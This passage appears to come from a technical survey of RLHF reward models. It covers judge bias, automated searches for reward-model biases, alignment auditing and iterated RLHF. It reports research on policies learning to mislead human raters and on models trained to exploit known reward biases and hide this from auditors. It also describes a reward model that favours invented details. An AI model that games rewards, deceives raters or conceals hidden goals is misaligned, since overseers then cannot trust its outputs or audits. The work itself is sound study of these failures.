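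These correlations come from only seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Without it, accuracy correlates with the policies' performance at 0.65 to 0.81, and the fidelity score at 0.81 to 0.92. The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro's assessment of which reasons are good, and a judge's written explanation may not describe what determined its verdict. These problems don't affect the difference in outcome between the two training runs, but that is only one pair of runs.

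### Preferences that differ between people

A single accuracy figure also hides differences in what users want. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that are both good by general standards, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. In most subject areas, human raters gave the answers that met those needs at least 4.9 out of 5 for factuality and the others at least 4.6. For meeting the user's needs, the scores were about 4.9 and 1.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. The reward models usually received no information about the user, so their scores could not take that person's needs into account.

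Ma and colleagues then ranked six reward models by their benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the answers obtained by using them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two older personalised benchmarks. Six models are too few to support the researchers' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, because a random order would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They point out that they estimated each model's accuracy from roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the accuracies precise but doesn't add models to the ranking.

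### When the raters are wrong

Even a reward model that agreed perfectly with human raters would not guarantee correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a policy more convincing without making it more correct. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small Llama model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs.

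For the questions, the researchers trained the policy with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers based the reward only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

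The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, correctness barely changed, but the raters approved more outputs in all three settings.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Rater errors before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
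|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues reported that the trained question-answering policy selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and that the trained coding policy wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

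In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question these results. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one of the three settings, reran the experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, they add that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

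The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often standard RLHF makes a policy misleading. But its measurement of rater error before any RLHF doesn't depend on the disputed training. Raters with three minutes per question were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. A reward model that matched such raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

More time and better tools can make ratings more reliable. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of having people check preference data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

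### Language models in place of raters

Because human ratings are expensive, many researchers use an LLM judge instead. Most of the judges that Frick and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes matched 63% to 69% of people's choices, about as many as the best reward models of the time. The wording of the instructions affected how often a judge agreed with people. GPT-4o mini matched 66.5% of the votes with one standard prompt and 62.8% with another.

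Newer judges don't always match people better. Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 (92.0% vs. 90.1%) but matched fewer of the Arena votes (62.7% vs. 69.8%). The newer model may give more weight to correctness and less to whatever else wins votes, in which case its lower agreement would be a sign of better judgement.

A model that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other still isn't equivalent to another person, because it can make the same mistake in every comparison. Collecting more of its verdicts won't remove that mistake, just as collecting more human ratings won't remove a preference that the raters share.

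One much-studied example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality statistically, and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that two older Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The self-preference was small, but it was about as large as the 0.02 difference in score between two leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

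Judges might prefer their own text because they recognise its style, or because they favour any text that seems familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, which removes most clues of style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't remove a preference for familiar writing.

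Scalar reward models also tend to favor text from their own model family, although their input doesn't include who wrote an answer. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked text from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. Since all of them ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain this. This result is stronger evidence of a family preference than the correlations with typical text that Fein and colleagues reported.

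### When a model defines the truth

The same problem affects experiments that use a judge or a gold reward model to measure whether a policy has improved. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained policies against small reward models and used the average score from a larger one, UltraRM-13b, as the measure of true quality. UltraRM-13b was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset also used in the experiment. If the preferences in that dataset favour a useless trait, the small models and UltraRM-13b may both reward it.

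Suppose that the gold model's score is q + b·t, where q is the real quality of an answer and t is the amount of some useless trait. Training then changes the gold score by

Δq + b·Δt.

Simulated experiments use a "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the data that trains a proxy reward model. They can only expose reward hacking that exploits biases the gold model doesn't share. For example, suppose the gold model wrongly adds 0.3 to a text's score for each unit of some trait. If the trait increases by 1 while quality falls by 0.2, the experiment reports an improvement of 0.1. The rise-and-fall curves from these experiments are still informative about how a proxy departs from the gold model, but they can miss errors that both models share.

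Comparisons between policies can also be wrong if a judge gives higher scores to text from its own model family, because a policy trained on that family's answers gains an advantage it might not have with human readers. Judges are also used to build benchmarks. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept only items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed around 30%. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

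Researchers can reduce the risk of relying on a biased judge by checking it against people or by repeating an experiment with another judge. Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of their benchmark pairs. But a language model had written one answer in each pair to meet the user's needs and the other to ignore them, so these pairs were probably easier to judge than two answers from similar policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* repeated its experiments with a second gold reward model and with a GPT judge, and the trends were similar. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model produced the result, though all three models could share a bias that people don't have.

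## How can a reward model's biases be found?

Comparing the average score of answers that have a trait with the average score of answers that don't can mislead a developer about whether a reward model favours that trait, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that penalises typos and is unaffected by tone would then seem to favour a positive tone.

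### Testing a suspected trait

Researchers get around this with counterfactual pairs, two answers to one prompt that differ, as far as possible, in a single trait. They usually make them by asking a language model to add the trait to an answer and change nothing else. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, take two measurements over many such pairs. For a trait A, the score difference is

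R(A) = average of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)].

The judge's win rate, J(A), is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the answer with trait A, counting a tie as half. A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours the trait but the judge more often prefers the answer without it.

Suppose that a developer tests whether a reward model favours answers that end with a needless compliment, using four prompts.

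| Prompt | Score without compliment | Score with compliment | Difference | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 | Without |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | −0.1 | Without |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | Tie |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | Without |

The score difference is 0.45 and the judge's win rate is 0.125 (0.5 / 4), so the compliment counts as a bias. Four pairs are too few to rule out chance, but if the result held up, it would matter because, under the amplification formula, an advantage of 0.45 multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 90 when β is 0.1.

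Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of people, so their test misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. It also misses traits that the judge doesn't penalize. An answer might not lose many comparisons because of a single "little goblin", even though users object when the word turns up in every conversation.

### When a rewrite changes too much

A language model asked to change one trait of a text often changes others. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was supposed to change. They also had answers rewritten to reverse their tone and then to restore it. The reward model's scores for the restored answers had a different distribution from its scores for the originals, which showed that the rewriting had changed more than the tone.

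Their solution is to rewrite twice and leave the original answer out of the comparison. Let y be an answer with the trait, y⁻ a rewrite that removes it, and y⁻⁺ a second rewrite that puts it back. They replace

r(y) − r(y⁻) with r(y⁻⁺) − r(y⁻).

Suppose a reward model subtracts half a point for typos, and tone has no effect on its scores. A cheerful answer with typos scores 1.0. A gloomy rewrite without typos scores 1.5, so comparing it with the original suggests that cheerfulness lowers the score by half a point. A second rewrite, cheerful and also without typos, scores 1.5. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct because tone has no effect.

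Reber and colleagues proved that this method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The method can fail if, for example, the rewriter makes answers more formal when it removes jokes but not when it adds them. The result can also depend on which answers the researchers start from, because adding a trait to answers that lack it may change the score by a different amount than removing it from answers that have it.

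Wang and colleagues instead used three rewriting models from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In their final test, they counted a trait as significant only if the evidence held for at least two of the three, since one might have made a mistake. For 16 of the 17 traits that reached this test, more than 90% of the rewritten answers contained the intended trait. A language model that saw only the pairs could usually identify which trait had changed.

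Using three rewriter models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not the effect of a change that all three make. To save money, Wang and colleagues compared most rewrites with the original texts, so if all three models corrected typos, the corrections would still affect the scores.

### Searching for unknown biases

Counterfactual pairs can test a trait only after someone has thought of it. Wang and colleagues automated that part as well. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for a how-to guide, and had language models generate user prompts for each. For every topic, the search then proceeds as follows:

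1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt in order of score and names features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model bias, because it might then just list the biases it knows from its training. After merging similar proposals, the search begins with 64 candidate traits.
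2. **Test.** A rewriting model adds each trait to a batch of answers, which gives a score difference and a judge's win rate.
3. **Keep the best.** The search discards many candidates with a low score difference or a high win rate. From the rest, it keeps those nearest the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each surviving trait. These compete with the survivors in the next round. After five rounds of testing, ten candidates remain.
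5. **Validate.** The researchers test the remaining candidates on new prompts with all three rewriters and correct the results for the number of traits tested. They then remove duplicates and traits that people wouldn't find undesirable.

The topics matter because a reward model may favour a feature on only one kind of prompt. Before the search, Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, the leading reward model in the tests by Fein and colleagues. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only one of the seven, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

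The search produced 17 candidate biases of this reward model, from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have carried out a search, and responding to requests for help with something unethical by describing the mistakes that usually get others caught.

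The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search found among questions about politics. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and this led to a series of related traits:

| Round | Trait | Score difference | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
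| 3 | Three spaces after every word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two traits, so a search that kept only traits with a positive score difference would have stopped there. They probably survived because the judge so strongly preferred responses without them. The researchers tested triple spaces on 240 prompts from each of the other topics and found the same preference in most, but not all, of the topics where users ask conversational questions.

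This bias may never affect a policy, since none of the original answers on the topic contained triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biases they found may be too far from a policy's normal writing for the policy to learn them.

A preference for invented details is more worrying. For questions about events that never happened, one candidate bias from the search was adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description of it, which was to include specific false details that were not obviously wrong. They told the rewriters to keep the length about the same and not to turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The reward model scored the answers with invented details 2.52 points higher on average (margin of error 0.51), and the judge's win rate was 0.156.

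Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 2.52 predicts that people would choose the answer with invented details 93% of the time, but the judge chose it in about 16% of pairs. The reward model can't look anything up, so it may treat specific details as a sign of a well-informed answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that such a preference helps explain why RLHF might make models more convincing without making them more accurate, though they didn't train a policy to test this.

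The case also shows that the search's description of a bias may cover only part of it. A developer who trained the reward model to reject unsourced quotations might not remove its preference for other invented details.

### How much does the search miss?

Improving a few traits over several rounds is more complicated than testing a long list once, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra rounds help. They compared three versions of the search, each with 320 candidates in total. One used five rounds with four variations per trait, one used three rounds with eight, and one tested all 320 in a single round.

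They judged the results partly by a measure that rewards strong biases and discounts near-duplicates. With the traits in descending order of score difference, and eᵢ as a vector that represents the meaning of trait i, it is

Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max_{j<i} ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩).

The term in angle brackets is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so a reworded version of an earlier trait adds almost nothing. The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases that passed validation, so the ranking could change with more runs.

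They also tested whether the first step would propose a bias they had planted in an ordinary reward model. To plant it, they added a fixed bonus to the score of every answer with a certain trait, along with random noise to imitate the effect of everything else. The three traits were opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists. They varied the noise only for the opening word, and the first step could still propose a relevant trait when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

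The share of sampled answers that had the trait mattered more, and the first step worked best when many answers had it and many did not. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because comparing answers can't reveal a trait that all of them have or all of them lack. If a trait occurs in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 64 answers has a 94% chance of not containing it. Later rounds can reach some rare traits by varying common ones, as they did with triple spaces, but this depends on luck.

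A different approach is to train a model to explain a reward model's choices. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of answers and had it name traits that might explain the difference in score. They then added each trait to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if adding the trait raised the score and removing it lowered the score. They used DPO to train the language model to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed.

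On one reward model, 48.4% of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of traits. Closely related GPT models did the rewriting in both training and evaluation. An explainer could therefore have learned to name traits whose rewrites have helpful side effects, and the evaluation might not have detected this.

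From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues derived six possible biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using more formal or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- covering more than the user asked for
- using more forceful wording
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

Nobody had to list these in advance. But the explainer can only identify differences that appear in the pairs it is given, and some of the six traits improve an answer in the right context.

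### Looking inside the reward model

Other methods try to identify what a reward model responds to from its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers that it computes for each piece of text. A single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If h is the internal state and z the list of features, the autoencoder computes

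z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to the original, and the second penalises active features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to guess what it represents.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, Riggs and Brinkmann studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters that was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on each of six layers, estimated how much each feature affected the reward, and removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure their effects.

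One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score of web addresses. A group of features responded to "Thank you. No problem!", and adding these words to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Adding a statement that the user was right and the model was wrong also raised the score.

A commenter found a likely source for some of these preferences by counting strings in the training comparisons. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer contained a web address, and in 199 pairs only the preferred one did. A reward model whose scores were based only on whether an answer contained a web address would learn a penalty of log(940 / 199), or 1.55 points. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which gives a penalty of 0.33.

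Removing the features usually explained only part of a difference in score. Riggs and Brinkmann couldn't confirm, by editing prompts, the features that seemed to respond to famous names and films. The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret, and they examined only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps. Another commenter asked whether the method finds anything that people wouldn't notice by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. Riggs and Brinkmann replied that the features can also reveal accidental changes in an edited answer, such as lost punctuation, but they had not compared the two approaches. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts to find biases with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than their search.

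Later work uses the features for narrower tasks. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how small changes can reverse a reward model's choice, such as adding a warning to the better answer and a statement to the worse one that it is "helpful and safe". A classifier that used sparse features detected such reversals much better than one that used the raw internal state. But the classifier was trained on examples of these changes, so it may not recognise new kinds. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar encoder to learn how sensitive a reward model is to attributes such as length and confidence. The system in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has a built-in autoencoder, so developers can trace each score to a small number of features. Someone still has to interpret those features and decide which are undesirable.

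### Scoring the whole vocabulary

When answers are very short, developers can find biases without first proposing traits to test. In a 2025 study of one-token replies, Christian and colleagues could score every possible answer because there were at most about 256,000. They found the low scores for the names of some groups this way, which a developer might not have thought to test.

The reward models also did not score "best" and "worst" as opposites. Many tokens scored badly as both the best thing ever and the worst, while a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both. When the prompt asked for the best thing, most of the reward models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. An audit that uses only positive questions may therefore reveal little about how a reward model ranks harmful answers.

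Scoring every possible answer is practical only for very short answers, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Longer answers matter because padding, flattery and invented evidence need more than one word. Christian and colleagues extended their work to longer sequences with an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise or lower the score, but such a search covers only a tiny part of the possibilities.

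### Auditing a model that exploits known biases

Without a full list of a reward model's biases, it is hard to know what an audit has missed. Anthropic researchers therefore trained a model to exploit a list of 52 supposed reward model biases and to hide this, then had four teams of people investigate it. The biases were invented, so the exercise tests whether auditors can infer the preferences a policy serves from its behaviour.

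Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents that described the biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they used DPO to reward answers that exploited all but five of the biases. The model also became more likely to exploit those five, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

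After the last stage, direct questioning almost never produced a confession, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed. In one, the model had to write the user's next message instead of its own. Before the last stage, the users it wrote complained about its unnecessary decimal places, but afterwards they asked only general questions. The researchers found one sparse feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. However, the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and they didn't test whether it would have helped an auditor who had no list of the biases.

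Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts at the original task. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal state and for searching its training data were essential. The researchers had used this task while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

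Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the replicated model with the Llama model it started from. Both models read the same ordinary text, and at each position the researchers calculated, for every token v,

Δ(v) = score of v as the next token in the trained model − its score in the starting model.

Researchers counted how often each token was among those with the largest increases. The most frequent included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements. At least a third of the 52 biases had a related token. With Spanish or multilingual text, the tokens included words for colours, which matched a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish.

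An auditor can use this method without suspecting a particular bias in advance, but the researchers matched the tokens to a list they already had. Without that list, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know that something about how the model treats this programming language had changed, but not that the model avoided one of its features. The model had also been trained on many documents that named these subjects, so a habit that a policy learned purely from rewards might leave a weaker trace.

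There is some evidence that the type of training matters this much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. Some models learned from documents about the behaviour and others from conversations that demonstrated it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

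The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, the agent identified more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, but the tool helped only modestly with models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

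This seems to contradict Anthropic's earlier finding that tools for looking inside a model were essential, but the two projects used different agents, target models and behaviours. *AuditBench* also found that agents often ignored useful evidence from a tool or couldn't distinguish it from noise. A stronger agent might benefit more from the same tools.

### Watching for new habits during training

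Developers can look for biases before a policy is finished by saving checkpoints during training, giving each one the same prompts and recording how often a trait appears. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did this for ten of their biases, using 100 prompts per bias and a language model to classify the answers. That many prompts is enough to detect a jump from 5% to 40%, but a developer would need about 2,300 answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

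The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Prompts that invite a trait show how strong it has become in its usual setting, and unrelated prompts show whether it is spreading. This is why OpenAI tracked creature words both with and without the Nerdy prompt. However, a rise in a trait's frequency doesn't show what caused it.

Comparing rollouts from the same task, as OpenAI did in its audit, gives a better indication of whether the reward is involved. For each task that has rollouts of both kinds, a developer can calculate

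average reward of rollouts with the trait − average reward of rollouts without it,

and then average the result over tasks. This removes differences between easy and hard tasks, and it uses answers that the policy really produced. As with the goblins, a developer still needs counterfactual pairs to check whether the trait itself earns the reward. A rare trait also provides few comparisons, because most tasks will have no rollouts that contain it.

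Both methods require developers to choose a trait to track. To find unexpected traits, developers could apply Kocher and colleagues' method to successive checkpoints and look for words that are becoming more likely. This might catch an overused word early, but it would be less useful for a habit such as inventing evidence, which isn't tied to particular words.

They could also repeat Wang and colleagues' search on the policy's latest rollouts. The original search used answers from six general-purpose models, not from a policy trained against Skywork-V2-8B, so it could easily miss traits that appear only after optimisation. New rollouts would contain such traits, but once nearly every answer has a trait, the first step of the search can no longer find a contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Including rollouts from earlier checkpoints would restore that contrast.

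## Does retraining the reward model correct its errors or reinforce them?

In iterated RLHF, raters can mark down answers in which the latest policy exploits the reward model's errors. But the policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model, so it influences how its own later answers are scored.

### Why a reward model becomes unreliable

Suppose that people prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that. With length ℓ in hundreds of words, let the true reward be ℓ up to 4 and 8 − ℓ afterwards. The starting model writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model can represent only a straight line, r = bℓ. The best fit to comparisons of these answers is b = 1, which matches the true reward exactly in that range. A policy trained against this reward model writes longer and longer answers, and the reward model ranks every pair of answers between 500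 and 700 words in the wrong order. More comparisons of answers between 100 and 300 words would still give b = 1.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the problem is general, because a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly and its best fit therefore depends on which answers people compared. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers produce the best reward model only for those answers, but training requires one that is accurate on the current policy's answers.

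They tried to get one without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. For answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the weight is

π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)].

In a summarisation task, a gold reward model scored the resulting policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The weights probably explain only part of this gain. They vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The researchers also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and in a single-run comparison this change alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Reweighting also cannot supply information that the old comparisons lack, so in the length example people would have to compare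 some longer answers.

### The steps of iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF collects such comparisons in rounds:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers decide which old comparisons to keep and fit a new reward model.
4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting policy, train it against the reward, and return to step 1.

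In step 3, developers can use only the latest comparisons, pool all of them, or draw equally from every round while keeping the total constant. In step 4, they can average the reward models' scores, take the lowest score, or average the models' weights into a single model. In step 5, they can restart from the SFT model, continue with the latest policy, or start from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights.

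The starting policy is important because the KL penalty usually measures distance from it. If every round restarts from the SFT model π₀, the ideal policy depends only on the current reward. If every round continues from the last policy, the rewards add up. Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the ideal policy after k rounds is

π₀(y | x) · exp[(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / β].

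An error counts in this sum once for each round whose reward model contains it. Ten rounds at β = 1 with the same half-point bonus therefore amplify a trait as much as a single round at β = 0.1. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in iterated DPO. When a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next round's reference, the distortion becomes part of the next objective.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

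Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices in a simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some experiments. Each round added 1,000 comparisons and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every method but one, which had four.

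In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model still had positive gold scores at that divergence, regardless of which comparisons the researchers kept. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

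Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, partly because the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round and the others had 1,000. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from all four rounds was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000. Which answers people compare also matters. Reward models trained on the latest comparisons alone had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, yet the policy no longer collapsed.

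Pooling may also help the reward model learn whether people like a trait that has become common, though the study did not test this. If a trait appears in a share p of the policy's answers, a share 2p(1 − p) of its answer pairs contain one answer with the trait and one without. This is half of the pairs when p is 50%, but only about 2% when p is 99%. A thousand new comparisons would then include about 20 that show whether people like the trait. Older comparisons, from before the trait spread, include a larger share of these mixed pairs. Developers could also pair the policy's answers with answers from the SFT model.

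Combining reward models helped less. With the smaller proxies, averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the newest proxy alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling.

The choice of starting policy could undo the benefit of a better reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become so uniform that later training had little variety to select from. Starting from a blend of weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

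This seems to conflict with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose policy improved even though they kept training the latest version. But they used a much stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05), so their policy had probably not collapsed before they updated the reward model. Restarting from the SFT model is safer, but it discards the progress of a policy that hasn't collapsed. It also doesn't remove a habit if developers have fine-tuned the SFT model on rollouts that contain it, as may have happened with OpenAI's creature words.

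### How retraining can preserve an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining can also fail to correct an error, even with perfectly accurate labels. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual training objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. If φ*(θ) is the reward model that best fits judgements of the policy's answers, the objective after retraining is

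F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

A change in θ affects F in two ways, so the gradient has two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, which the researchers call parameter steering, accounts for the policy's indirect effect on its scores through the reward model. Changing the policy changes its answers, and retraining on judgements of those answers changes the reward model and the scores it gives.

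The same split applies to single answers. A policy that took both terms into account would maximise the effective reward

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would shift if answer y counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters most increases the policy's average reward. Their inner product estimates how much the policy would raise or lower its future scores by writing y. This product is typically negative when the reward model overrates y and raters correct the mistake, because future scores then fall, and typically positive when the reward model underrates y.

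PPO and similar methods leave out the steering term, so they reinforce overrated answers as much as good ones. The policy learns to produce the overrated answers. Retraining the reward model on raters' judgements lowers those answers' scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other answers that the new reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure "alignment collapse".

In some cases, retraining never corrects the reward model's errors. The simplest example replaces an answer with a list of 50 numbers, y. Three of the numbers matter to people, and the best value for each of the other 47 is zero. The reward is a weighted sum, w · y, which starts with weights near 1 on the three useful numbers and small random weights on the rest. The objective also penalizes large numbers, which stands in for the KL penalty.

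In an idealised version, the policy finds the exact optimum, y = w / β, in every round. Retraining on that answer adds a multiple of y to w. Because y is itself a multiple of w, this can change the scale of w but not its direction. The unwanted weights persist because every answer contains useful and useless numbers in the same proportion, so retraining cannot separate them. Similarly, no comparison in the earlier example could separate length from good explanation, because the two always rose together.

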